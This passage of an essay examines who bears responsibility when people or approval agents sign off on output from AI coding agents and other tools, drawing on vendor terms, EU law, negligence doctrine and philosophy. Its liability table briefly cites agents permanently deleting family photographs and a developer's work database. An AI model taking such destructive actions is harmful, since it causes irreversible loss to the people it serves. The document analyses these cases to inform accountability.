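| Optional | A review that the documentation only recommends | Review bots that comment but cannot block a merge |

On a single scale, Cursor's approval agent would count as enforced oversight, even though no person need have looked at the change.

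Farrag and Saber's main list has 15 compulsory checks, but "compulsory" only describes what happens while a check is switched on. Teams can turn 13 of the 15 on or off, or may be able to bypass them. For nine of the 15, the vendors do not clearly state whether the check is on by default.

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes an advisory review, after which work can continue despite a rejection, from an effective gate, where a rejection changes what can happen next. A gate with a bypass is therefore only as effective as the restrictions on who may use the bypass. When a rule about permitted authors blocks Copilot, GitHub suggests giving Copilot a bypass.

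### Products that approve code

Cursor's approval agent rates the risk of each pull request and can approve those below a threshold the customer sets. It withholds approval if one of Cursor's AI reviewers has found a problem that needs human attention. Anysphere says the agent does not replace a full code review.

Bots have merged routine updates for years under fixed rules, such as "merge if the tests pass". Cursor's agent instead assesses the particular change before approving it. GitHub's log has a field that marks agents, but Cursor's automations can run under the account of the person who configured them. Farrag and Saber found no page on whether GitHub would mark an approval made that way as an agent's.

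In September GitHub introduced a similar feature. According to *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators can let Copilot's reviewer give approvals that count towards the number a team requires. The feature is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. New changes to the pull request cancel the approval.

The announcement does not specify whether the reviewer may approve code that Copilot's own coding agent wrote. If so, a team could satisfy a rule requiring a second approver without involving a second person. The two products might also misinterpret "closed account" in the same way, as Citibank's three reviewers all misunderstood the PRINCIPAL field.

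### What users agree to

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents from nine providers as they stood in February 2026. The provider typically gave users whatever rights it had in the output and made them responsible for whether it was correct and lawful. Liability terms varied. Replit required users to cover its losses from their use of the platform. Anthropic limited its total liability to the amount the user had paid or $100, whichever was greater. OpenAI protected enterprise customers against some claims about output, but not if they had disabled or ignored relevant safety features.

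Treude mainly criticises these documents for treating delegation as ordinary use. Under them, a user has the same responsibility after accepting one suggested line as after leaving an agent to plan and carry out a whole change. Treude proposed attaching responsibility to separate events, such as approving a plan or merging a change, and Farrag and Saber's map develops that idea.

The current terms follow this pattern. Under Anysphere's *Terms of Service* for individuals, the user is responsible for "evaluating, and bearing all risks associated with, the use of any Suggestions". *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025) reports that Anysphere added its warning about these risks in June 2025. Another clause makes users solely responsible for the effects if they turn on a feature that runs code without confirmation. Neither clause mentions an agent that approves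 pull requests.

Business customers get somewhat better terms under Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement*. They must evaluate the risks of using suggestions, but Anysphere promises that the service will work substantially as documented. It also promises to cover third-party claims that a suggestion infringes intellectual property, with several exceptions. For most other claims, its liability is limited to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. For individuals, the limit is six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater.

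The promise about documentation could matter if the approval agent fails. If the agent approved a change it had rated above the customer's threshold, the customer could argue that the product had not worked as documented. That argument would be much harder to make if the agent had wrongly rated a harmful change as low-risk.

The other vendors also place duties on users, though not always the same ones:

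- GitHub requires individual users to review, test and validate output. Farrag and Saber found no such express duty in three documents for its volume customers, though other law may still impose one.
- Anthropic's consumer terms, which cover Claude Code on individual plans according to Anthropic, tell users to confirm accuracy independently before relying on output. Its commercial terms make customers evaluate whether output suits their purpose.
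- Farrag and Saber found no duty to check output from Devin, but they had collected only Cognition's website terms. Cognition's *Enterprise Terms of Service* make business customers responsible for all uses of the service that result from their access.

### When review becomes a ritual

A duty to evaluate output assumes that someone has time to do it. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that at high volume nobody does. They distinguish authority, the formal right to make a decision, from capacity, which means having enough time, attention and access to the code to understand the decision and how it could go wrong. A "responsibility vacuum" exists for a decision D if D has taken effect and no party E has both:

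Occurred(D) and, for every E, not (Authority(E, D) and Capacity(E, D))

Suppose a reviewer has six hours a day and needs 30 minutes to understand each change properly, which allows for 12 changes a day. If ten agents each produce six changes a day, 60 need approval, and the reviewer has six minutes for each. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that past some ratio of changes to reviewing capacity, people stop judging the changes and approve them based on substitute signals, such as a green mark showing that the tests passed. They call this "ritual review". Such an approval looks the same in the log as one that followed a careful reading.

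They argue that adding automated tests makes the problem worse, because each passing test gives reviewers another reason not to read the code. They offer no data for this, though the flight-simulator experiments make it plausible. Like the automated aid in those experiments, extra tests could still improve the overall result while making each human approval less informative.

Reviewers do appear to be under pressure. *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) describes verification as the biggest emerging bottleneck when agents work in parallel. Romanchuk and Bondar give organisations three options: limit changes to the number people can check, make someone responsible for a whole batch or system, or let software approve changes and hold the organisation responsible for the results. With the last option, at least, nobody has to pretend that a named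 person judged each change.

The word "vacuum" overstates the problem, however. Perhaps nobody could properly judge the change that hid the suspended accounts, but someone with authority decided how many agents to run and how many reviewers to employ. That person could see without knowing the code deeply that 60 changes a day were too many for one reviewer. Whoever set up the process may therefore bear the responsibility that nobody can fairly bear for the individual change.

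### Whether the user should bear the risk

The customer knows what a "closed account" is in its business and whether the list belongs to a hobby club or a bank. Anysphere cannot reliably judge either from the code, and the same mistake might cost one customer nothing and another millions. The customer can also test the change, release it to a few people first and reverse it. If vendors had to pay for every consequence, they would probably charge cautious customers for the risks that careless ones take. These are good reasons for making the customer responsible for how it uses the code.

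But the customer's ability to check the agent's work depends largely on the vendor, which designs agents to work in parallel and chooses the default settings. In July 2026, for example, turning on GitHub's Code Quality feature also made Copilot review every pull request. GitHub (2026) reversed this in August after users said that adding a reviewer should be their choice. A vendor could as easily choose a default that removes a check.

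A vendor can also learn from failures across many customers, while each customer sees only its own. According to Treude, developers might not see the terms until they open an account.

Anysphere's position is especially awkward because it sells an agent that decides whether to approve code, while its terms warn that AI models can struggle with "complex tasks that require reasoning, judgment and decision-making". Its best defence is that the agent is meant for low-risk changes, but deciding which changes are low-risk also requires judgement.

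Jarmak's principle, "Assign responsibility only where control exists", suggests a fairer division. The customer would be responsible for the threshold and approval criteria it chose, the instructions it gave and how it released the code. Anysphere would be responsible for how reliably its agent applies those settings to a particular change. The current terms are reasonable when a developer reads a suggested line before using it, but much less so when the vendor's product approves the change.

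### People outside the contract

The contracts divide responsibility between the vendor and the customer, which is often a company. They do not determine which of the company's employees deserves blame. A developer whose name is on the approval may have had no say in how many agents the company runs.

The contracts also cannot settle what either company owes to someone who never agreed to them. Suppose one of the hidden accounts belongs to a woman whose service the company suspended by mistake, and staff never contact her because she is missing from the list. Anysphere's business agreement gives outsiders no rights, but it cannot remove a claim she may have under general law, such as one for negligence. Some statutes also override contract terms between the two companies.

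If she sued and won, the agreement could still affect which company finally paid. Anysphere promises to cover third-party claims only if they concern intellectual property. The customer must cover claims that its data infringes someone's rights and claims arising from use that breaks the agreement. An ordinary programming error seems to fit neither promise, so each company would probably bear whatever a court ordered it to pay. But Anysphere might argue that the customer broke the agreement by failing to evaluate the code. The customer would then need evidence that someone had checked the code, and an approval in the log would not be enough.

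## Statutes and the SCHUFA ruling: tool makers, deployers and overseers

The contracts for coding agents make the user responsible for errors, regardless of what the product displayed. Under some laws, responsibility depends instead on a step that an outsider can verify, such as whether the program offered a chance to correct the mistake. The simplest of these laws is an American rule about typing errors.

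### A typing error and a confirmation screen

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a model statute from 1999. Every US state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 10, which is state law in the West Virginia Legislature's *§39A-1-10. Effect of change or error*, for example, lets a person undo an automated transaction made by mistake if she meets these conditions:

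- She is an individual, and she made the error while dealing with a program acting for someone else.
- The program gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct the error.
- On learning of the error, she promptly tells the other side about it and says that she did not intend to be bound.
- She takes reasonable steps to return what she received, or to destroy it if the other side tells her to.
- She has not used it or benefited from it.

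Suppose a woman wants 10 boxes of paper at $40 each but types 100. If the shop's website places the order as soon as she presses Enter, she can write to the shop when she sees the receipt, send the boxes back unopened and owe nothing. If the website first shows "100 boxes, $4,000" with Edit and Confirm buttons, and she presses Confirm without reading, she loses the protection of section 10 and has to rely on the general law of mistake. That usually means showing that the shop had reason to know of her error or that holding her to the order would be unconscionable.

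The screen has this effect whether or not she reads it. The drafters wanted to give businesses a reason to build such screens. This is fair for a web shop, because the screen costs the shop almost nothing and a person who wanted 10 boxes can easily see that 100 is wrong. A screen that showed only "Your order is ready" should not count, because she could not use it to correct the quantity.

Section 10 protects people from their own slips but not from a tool's misreading of what they meant. If a customer types "ten boxes" into a shop's chatbot and it records 100, the customer has made no error. The official comments call this a system error and leave it to other rules. The same applies if the customer's own shopping agent misunderstands the request. The protection for individuals would not have helped Citibank either, since a bank is not an individual.

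Another part of section 10 does cover companies. If two parties agree on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party can undo a mistake the other would have caught by following it. A business that skips an agreed check therefore bears the risk of errors the check would have caught.

### A credit score that counted as the decision

Under section 10, a person can lose her remedy because of a screen that nobody read. European data protection law gives much less weight to a human step that only repeats a machine's output.

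Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation might hope to avoid the article by having an employee sign every decision.

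SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused credit to a consumer because of a SCHUFA score, and the consumer asked SCHUFA to explain how it had calculated the score and to delete the data. According to the National Law Review, SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision, because any harm came from the lender's independent decision.

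The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) disagreed. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, it held that the score itself is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract.

Verfassungsblog (2023) identifies two arguments in the ruling. The first is that, according to the German court that referred the case, an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The second is that treating only the lender's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection. A person subject to an automated decision is entitled to meaningful information about the logic behind it, but the lender would have to explain a calculation it had never seen, while SCHUFA, which knew how the score was calculated, would have no duty to explain it.

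The duty to comply with Article 22 therefore falls on the credit agency "rather than just on the lender", according to Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. The lender keeps its own duties, but its approval no longer exempts the company that made the score from Article 22. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person has not objected.

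A credit agency's legal position now depends on how its customers use its score. The score is a decision if a bank simply follows it, but only advice if the bank investigates every applicant. The agency can fairly complain about this, since it may not know what each bank does. But it sells the score for use in lending and can ask its customers how they use it, which an applicant cannot do.

A high refusal rate is also imperfect evidence of strong reliance. A bank might refuse 98 of 100 applicants with poor scores because its staff copy the score, or because they study each file and nearly always agree with it. Like Claude Code's 97% approval rate, the refusal rate shows how often people agreed with the tool, but not whether they checked its output first. It would be more useful to know what staff looked at besides the score, and what they decided when the rest of the file contradicted it.

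The CJEU left the administrative court in Wiesbaden, where the case began, to decide whether German law contains a valid exception for credit scoring. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* notes that national legislators may not fix the balance between the competing interests in advance.

In February 2025 the CJEU developed the right to an explanation in a case from Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer could demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula would not be enough. One acceptable way to give this account is to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. The concrete questions in TiCoder similarly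 let a person judge a rule by its effect on a case.

The SCHUFA ruling matters for tools that score or classify people before somebody signs, such as software that ranks job applicants. An employer does not necessarily make the ranking a human decision by appointing a reviewer to accept it. The ruling has no bearing on the contractor's folder or the Revlon payment, because neither involved an automated assessment of a person.

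### What the AI Act asks of makers and deployers

The SCHUFA ruling gives organisations a reason to make human review meaningful, but it does not describe what good review requires. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, is meant to do so for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. These include many systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and some that are part of regulated products such as medical devices.

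Most of the tools discussed so far fall outside that group. A coding agent or shopping agent is not high-risk merely because it writes code or buys things. The ordering software at UCSF multiplied two numbers, following rules that people had written, so it would probably not count as AI.

The European Commission's *Article 14* covers the human oversight that a tool maker must build into its design, and *Article 26* covers the deployer's duties.

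| | Tool maker (Article 14) | Deployer (Article 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers | Enable them to understand the system's limits and interpret its output correctly | Choose people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| Automation bias | Enable overseers to remain aware of it | Not mentioned |
| Faults | Enable overseers to override the output and stop the system | Monitor the system, and suspend it and report if it may present a risk |

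Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and, for many uses, tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. Neither article places a duty on the overseer personally. If an employee approves a bad output, regulators would ask whether the maker had designed for oversight and whether the employer had chosen and supported the right person. "Authority" and "support" would matter for an overseer like the nurse at UCSF, who was new to the ward and did not feel able to stop the process.

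Article 14 defines automation bias as a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. The maker must enable people to remain aware of this tendency, a much weaker requirement than enabling them to resist it. In Skitka's experiments, training students about the bias led them to follow fewer wrong recommendations but did not help them notice what the aid had missed. A maker may therefore satisfy an inspector by adding a paragraph about the bias to its manual, even if the paragraph does not help users notice what the system missed.

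Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the division of duties between makers and deployers does not match the causes of automation bias, some of which lie in the workplace. A maker can design a clear screen, but it cannot decide how many cases an employee must approve each day. The deployer decides that, and Article 26 expressly preserves its freedom to organise its resources. "Necessary support" could be read to include enough time for each case, though the article does not say so. Laux and Ruschemeier question whether the Act should regulate the risk itself instead of requiring awareness, and propose that technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI.

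Under a stricter rule for certain biometric systems, at least two competent people must each verify an identification separately before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border control. Separate verification should prevent people from wrongly trusting earlier checks, as they did at UCSF, but not from sharing a misunderstanding, as they did at Citibank.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for the main group of high-risk systems in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new dates:

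- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including credit assessment and employment
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices

Even then, the rules will generally not apply to a high-risk system already on the market until its design changes significantly. Makers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, whether or not the design changes. The same amendment softened a general duty that already applied to organisations that make or use AI. They must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, but no longer have to ensure that this understanding is sufficient.

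### Software under the new Product Liability Directive

The AI Act provides for fines, but an injured person usually wants compensation. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lets individuals claim compensation from the maker of a defective product without proving that the maker was careless. It expressly includes software. According to its recitals (introductory notes), this covers software supplied as an online service, and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers.

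The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 settled that date. Member states must write the rules into national law by 9 December, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Older products remain under the 1985 directive that this one replaces.

Only some kinds of harm qualify. The table applies the test to cases like those described earlier, assuming each happened in the EU and involved a newly marketed, defective tool.

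| Harm | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A patient's injury from an overdose | Yes | Personal injury |
| An agent's permanent deletion of family photographs | Yes | Loss of data not used for work |
| An agent's deletion of a developer's work database | No | Data used for work |
| A bank's mistaken payment | No | Purely financial, and the victim is a company |
| Two badly placed concert seats | No | Purely financial |
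| A leaked price list | No | A leak does not by itself give rise to a claim |

The directive therefore offers no remedy for most failed payments, purchases and access rules, but it strongly favours victims of physical injury. Suppose a European hospital buys new ordering software in 2027, and a doctor's entry in the wrong unit leads to an overdose like the one at UCSF.

The software is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given its reasonably foreseeable use. Under the recitals (Council of the European Union, 2024), this use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a user's foreseeable lapse in concentration. The maker could not simply argue that the doctor should have read the unit. It could not rely on an alert either, because a warning is not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe. A court could also consider that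 a dose alert is meant to prevent harm and that this one failed.

The patient would still have to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the court can order the maker to disclose evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The same presumption applies if the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies, and if the courts treat it as such a rule, a failure to design for human oversight could help a patient win compensation. The maker can try to rebut the presumption in either case.

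Mistakes by the doctor, pharmacist and nurse would not reduce what the maker owed the patient, because the directive does not allow a reduction for the acts of third parties. The maker could not limit that liability by contract, but it could try to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law.

The result changes if the approver is also the victim, because a court may reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person was at fault. For example, a man with diabetes might ask an app for "my usual dose", and the app might turn this into an instruction for 50 units of insulin instead of 5. The screen shows 50, he approves it without looking, and he falls into a coma. His inattention was foreseeable, which supports the argument that the app was defective, but a court may also treat it as fault and award him less. The directive leaves the size of the reduction open, but a court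 that took the recital on lapses of concentration seriously would have good reason to keep it small for a single hurried tap.

The maker can argue in its defence that the hospital's configuration caused the problem and that the software was safe as supplied. The hospital would probably not become a manufacturer by choosing one of the available settings, but it could by substantially modifying the software and then putting it into service. A maker can also escape liability by proving that, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, no one could have discovered the defect.

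According to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. For injuries of this kind, the directive fills much of the gap that Matthias described for learning machines, because it makes the manufacturer pay without proof that anyone could have predicted the machine's behaviour.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people suing a deployer or other defendant for fault by letting courts presume in some cases that the fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The European Commission withdrew the proposal on 11 February 2025, according to Lexis+. Claims for financial loss and claims against deployers therefore depend largely on the law of each member state.

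### Negligence and California's AB 316

The United States has no federal equivalent of the directive, but some states have passed narrower laws. *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has stopped people and companies from defending themselves in court by blaming an AI system that they built, changed or used. They can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, that their conduct did not cause it, or that another person, such as the approver, was at fault.

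Without a special statute, an injured person usually has to prove negligence. The Justice Speakers Institute summarises the test as whether someone owed a duty of care, breached it by failing to act as a reasonable person would, and so caused foreseeable harm. It argues that this test can apply to developers, deployers and end users.

A well-known formula for the second element comes from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. A precaution is reasonable if

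B < P × L

where B is its cost, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm. The formula shows why the case against an approver and the case against a tool maker can come apart.

Suppose the access tool in the folder example drops an end date from one rule in 2,000, and each error causes a $10,000 loss. The expected loss is $5 per rule. Reading a rule carefully costs $1 of the manager's time and catches half the errors, which saves $2.50 on average, so skipping the reading is careless. The tool maker could add an automatic check for missing dates for $200,000. Spread over a million rules, that is 20 cents each, so omitting the check is also careless.

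If the tool improves and drops only one date in 20,000, the expected loss falls to 50 cents per rule. The manager's reading still costs a dollar but saves only 25 cents, so by this formula she may reasonably skip it. The maker's check still costs 20 cents and could save up to 50 cents. As the tool becomes more reliable, the argument that the approver was negligent weakens sooner than the same argument about the maker.

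Courts rarely do this arithmetic, and a jury may think that anyone who signs something should read it. The result also depends on the stakes, since a careful reading is worth far more than a dollar when the document is a medical order. The approver's knowledge matters too. Lawfare argues that holding only the developer accountable makes little sense if a doctor uses an AI tool while fully aware of its error rate. That is persuasive if the doctor could choose another tool or had time to check, but less so if the hospital required the tool and set the pace of work.

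Claims against tool makers face practical obstacles. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that lawyers have struggled to say what standard of care applies to software developers, and that consumers usually have to accept contracts in which developers disclaim all liability. American courts also often reject negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses. That rule would affect many of the payments and purchases that the EU directive leaves out.

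These obstacles can change, however. In *Agentic AI Part II*, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects the outcome for consumer agents to depend partly on the disclosures and confirmations built into the agent's workflow. The firm also warns, according to PYMNTS, that conduct that seems reasonable today may look negligent once industry standards become established. For example, if most access tools warned about missing end dates, a maker whose tool did not would have more trouble defending the omission.

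American courts may also hold a tool's maker directly liable for decisions its customers adopt. In a case against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, a court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that the tool acted as an agent of the employers using it. This resembles the SCHUFA ruling. Letting the claims proceed did not establish that Workday had done anything wrong.

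### When several companies' agents act together

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues for refining existing tort law rather than replacing it. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, he thinks AI raises distinctive liability problems only where a system is complex or benefits people other than its users. He seems to be right about cases involving a single tool with one maker and one deployer, which include most of the incidents described so far, because courts are used to deciding who could have prevented an overdose or a bad payment.

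Responsibility is harder to assign when agents work in a chain. Srinivasan (2026) describes one company's agent handing a task to a second company's agent, which calls a third. Their interaction causes harm that no single agent's output would have caused. The user approved the task, but nobody chose that combination of agents, because the first agent put it together while working. American product law has rules for makers of component parts, but Srinivasan argues that these rules assume the components stay the same.

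AB 316 would help the victim only partly, because it would stop each of the three companies from blaming its own AI but not from blaming one of the other companies. Under the EU directive, several liable companies can each have to pay the victim in full, and a court must consider the foreseeable effects of products that work together. But a manufacturer does not become responsible for another company's component merely by making a connection technically possible, and the company behind the first agent might say it had done no more than that. This argument would be weak if the agent selected the other agents, since the company designed it to do so.

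The think tank interface warns that it may be hard to hold anyone liable if neither the developer nor the user intended or could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, published on 2 December, still finds essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for the developers of the underlying models. Those developers are often one step further from the victim than the company whose name is on the tool. In the folder example, the access tool might run on a language model from a company that has no contract with the manager and has never seen the approval screen. Yet a misreading by that model could put the same faulty rule before thousands of approvers.

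## Whether showing the translation moves responsibility to the approver

If a language model puts the same faulty rule before thousands of approvers, the tool maker has an obvious defence: every one of them saw the rule and pressed Approve. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contains a short version of this defence. Agreement passes responsibility for safe use to the end user, it argues, and the provider keeps only the responsibility for serious bugs. Spelled out for an approval screen, the argument runs:

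1. The tool showed the approver the translation.
2. She could understand it.
3. She had a real chance to notice the error and refuse.
4. She approved freely.
5. Whoever approves something under those conditions takes on responsibility for the result.
6. So the tool maker no longer has that responsibility.

The last line does not follow from the others, which show at most that the approver is responsible too. Releasing the tool maker requires the further premise that the approver can be responsible only if the tool maker no longer is. A tool maker therefore has to show both that its approval screen met the conditions and that this premise is true.

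### What the approver saw and understood

If a screen repeats the manager's own sentence instead of the rule, it has not shown her the translation. Showing her one action at a time may not be enough either, because some violations are visible only across several actions. Hossain and colleagues call these violations cumulative, such as the invoice file for the auditor, and distinguish them from local violations, which are visible in a single action.

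No display shows everything, and nobody could approve anything if it had to. To move responsibility to the approver, the display only has to show the point on which the artefact went wrong, somewhere the approver would look. A shopping cart that lists blue shoes does this for a user who wanted red ones. But the same screen can show one error and hide another, so an approver might be responsible for a wrong price but not for a missing end date.

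Understanding is a harder condition to meet. Programmers judging incorrect postconditions did no better than chance, even though they could all read code. A person who doesn't understand something can be expected to ask or refuse only if she knows she doesn't understand it, and the programmers were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

A display can even create this confidence. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) cites a criticism of saliency maps, a type of explanation produced after an AI system makes a decision. These maps highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier's decision but don't show how the classifier used them, so a viewer can feel she understands the decision when she doesn't.

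### A chance to notice, and a choice

Saying that an approver "could have noticed" a problem can mean that anyone who read the line would have seen it, or that this person, at this point in her day, had a fair chance of reading the line properly. Tool makers can usually make their case sound convincing with only the first meaning, but whether blame is fair depends more on the second. Anthropic's testers could presumably all read the dangerous command, yet about 86% of them approved it.

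Matthias gives an example of someone who operates a machine with little control over it. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks we would not hold the technician responsible. An approver has a somewhat weaker excuse, because she could have slowed down, whereas the technician could do nothing about the storm. So the comparison supports reducing her responsibility but not removing it, and the size of the reduction depends on what she would have had to give up to slow down.

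Refusing can also be much harder than approving. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes interviews by Lee, Mutlu and Lee with 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management who regularly used AI systems for decisions. In some workplaces, the system's output was the default. One participant said that choosing anything else "feels like the decision that needs defending", and another said that ignoring the system "breaks everything for everyone else". In other workplaces, the system itself approved or denied loans, and the worker had to explain the outcome to the customer. The researchers interviewed only workers and chose contrasting cases instead of a representative sample, so the study doesn't show how common these arrangements are.

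Ordinary pressure at work doesn't usually make an approval unfree, and it doesn't cancel the approver's responsibility. A delivery driver who speeds to keep to a schedule is still responsible for speeding.

But the approver's free choice doesn't necessarily relieve the tool maker of responsibility. Blomberg argues in *How to be morally responsible for another’s free intentional action* that a person can be fully blameworthy for someone else's free act, though not necessarily the only one to blame, if they cause it by intentionally creating the conditions for it. That would cover a company that deliberately designs a screen so that people approve without reading, but not one that is merely careless, because nobody there intends the bad approval. The case against a careless company has to rest on what it could foresee.

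### Agreeing to be the one who checks

Matthias's account of ordinary machines supports the idea that approval brings responsibility. He thinks an operator accepts responsibility by using a machine as its manual describes. Even a candle has an implicit manual, since everyone knows how to use one. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because users don't expect candles to explode.

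A language model has no manual that specifies what it will write. An approval screen seems to solve this problem for a single act, because the approver sees the output before it takes effect and doesn't have to predict it.

Matthias considers a similar solution in a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer from images of cells. A human expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He dismisses this because the software is for places without an expert, and adds that if every machine could have an expert, nobody would need the machine.

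That argument overlooks that checking a result can be far easier than producing it. A doctor who sees "38½ tablets" can immediately tell that something is wrong. His point does hold where checking takes as much skill and time as doing the work, as it often does for a specification in formal logic. An approver who cannot read the specification cannot rely on the screen for guidance.

Approvers who were too busy or too inexpert to check may still be at fault for having agreed to a role they could not perform. A driver who falls asleep has no control over the car when it crashes, but we blame him for setting out exhausted. Similarly, a head of engineering who volunteers to approve 60 changes a day, knowing that she can judge only 12, can't excuse a bad approval by saying there were too many.

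I can't find a good general defence of the approver against this argument, but it applies only to people who could have known how hard the role would be and could have turned it down.

 

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) proposes four criteria for judging whether a role is appropriate. The role should be clearly described, suit its context, be achievable with the skills and support available to the person, and not conflict with their other duties. Taking over an autonomous vehicle instantaneously is the paper's example of an unachievable role. If an employer gives a junior employee such a role and she has no realistic way to decline, most of the earlier fault is the employer's.

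### Responsibility added or moved

Suppose an approval screen meets every condition. It shows "No end date" in large letters, the manager has plenty of time, nobody is pressuring her, and she clicks Approve without looking. She is to blame for the leak that follows, but her approval doesn't change the fact that the product team released the translator knowing that it dropped dates.

*Responsibility and the 'Pie Fallacy'* (2021) argues that how responsible someone is for an outcome depends on facts about that person, the outcome and the relationship between them, not on how responsible anyone else is. The pie fallacy is the belief that each outcome comes with a fixed amount of responsibility to divide among the people responsible. If two guards both fall asleep on duty, one guard's failure doesn't make the other less guilty. And if blame did divide, a murderer could reduce his share by recruiting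 helpers.

A damages award does divide. If a court awards the client D for the leak, and the manager's company and the tool maker finally pay c and t, then:

c + t = D

If D is $100,000, raising the company's share from $30,000 to $50,000 lowers the tool maker's from $70,000 to $50,000. The total is fixed because damages compensate for the loss only once. Blame and the duty to explain have no fixed total. But people use "responsible" for all of these, so they can easily assume that blame is divided the way damages are. Philosophers' vocabulary encourages this. *Responsibility Gaps*, for example, describes a gap as a "deficit" in the moral "accounting books".

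The SCHUFA ruling is a legal example of adding responsibility without moving it, because the lender kept its duties after the court decided that the credit agency had duties too.

One person's role can still lower another's blame if the other had good reason to rely on them. A company that sells explosives to a licensed demolition firm can reasonably expect the firm to clear the site. If the firm fails to, the seller is largely blameless because of that expectation, not because the firm has used up the blame. A tool maker can similarly argue that it released an imperfect translator because it reasonably expected approvers to catch the errors. This is a much better defence than the parcel version, but it depends on how well approvers check and what the tool maker knew about that.

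Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* takes the idea of addition furthest. It argues that harm caused by AI leaves an abundance of responsible people, not a shortage. By responsibility, Kiener means answerability. A person is answerable for a harm, even without being at fault, if they caused it and had a prior obligation to guard against that kind of harm. His main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver may be blameless, but he would wrong the parents if he treated the death as nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened and an acknowledgement of his part in it.

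By this test, the product team, the administrator who skipped the review and the manager are all answerable to the client. Kiener admits that most philosophers don't recognise answerability without fault as genuine moral responsibility, and he calls his case an inference to the best explanation, not a conclusive argument.

People who share responsibility with many others may stop feeling it. Medsker and Virmani (2026) write in *The accountability vacuum* that when AI agents fail, "the failure is everyone’s and no one’s". *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports growing evidence that AI weakens users' sense of responsibility for the consequences of decisions. Kiener accepts that an abundance of responsibility is difficult to handle in practice. But an organisation can deal with this by deciding who must check what and who must speak to the victim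 first, without pretending that everybody else is blameless.

### Automation bias as an excuse and as a warning

Automation bias affects the responsibility of both the approver and the designer. It can excuse the approver on the grounds that a reasonable person in her place would also have missed the error.

The weakness of this excuse is that common behaviour isn't necessarily reasonable. Speeding is careless even on a road where most drivers do it, and approving without reading isn't acceptable just because most people do it. The excuse is stronger when people fail despite trying. In the flight simulations, neither training about automation bias nor a second crew member reduced the errors people made when the aid gave no alert. It is hard to call a lapse unreasonable if people with that training or support make it too. An approver who read the screen but didn't notice that something was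 missing has a much better excuse than one who never looked at it.

The same evidence gives the tool maker reason to expect that approvers will miss errors. Suppose an access tool writes a million rules a year, one in 2,000 has a missing end date, and approvers catch a fifth of those. The tool then produces 500 bad rules a year, and 400 of them take effect. Neither an approver nor the tool maker can tell in advance whether a particular rule will be among the 400, but the tool maker can predict the total quite well and reduce it by changing the screen.

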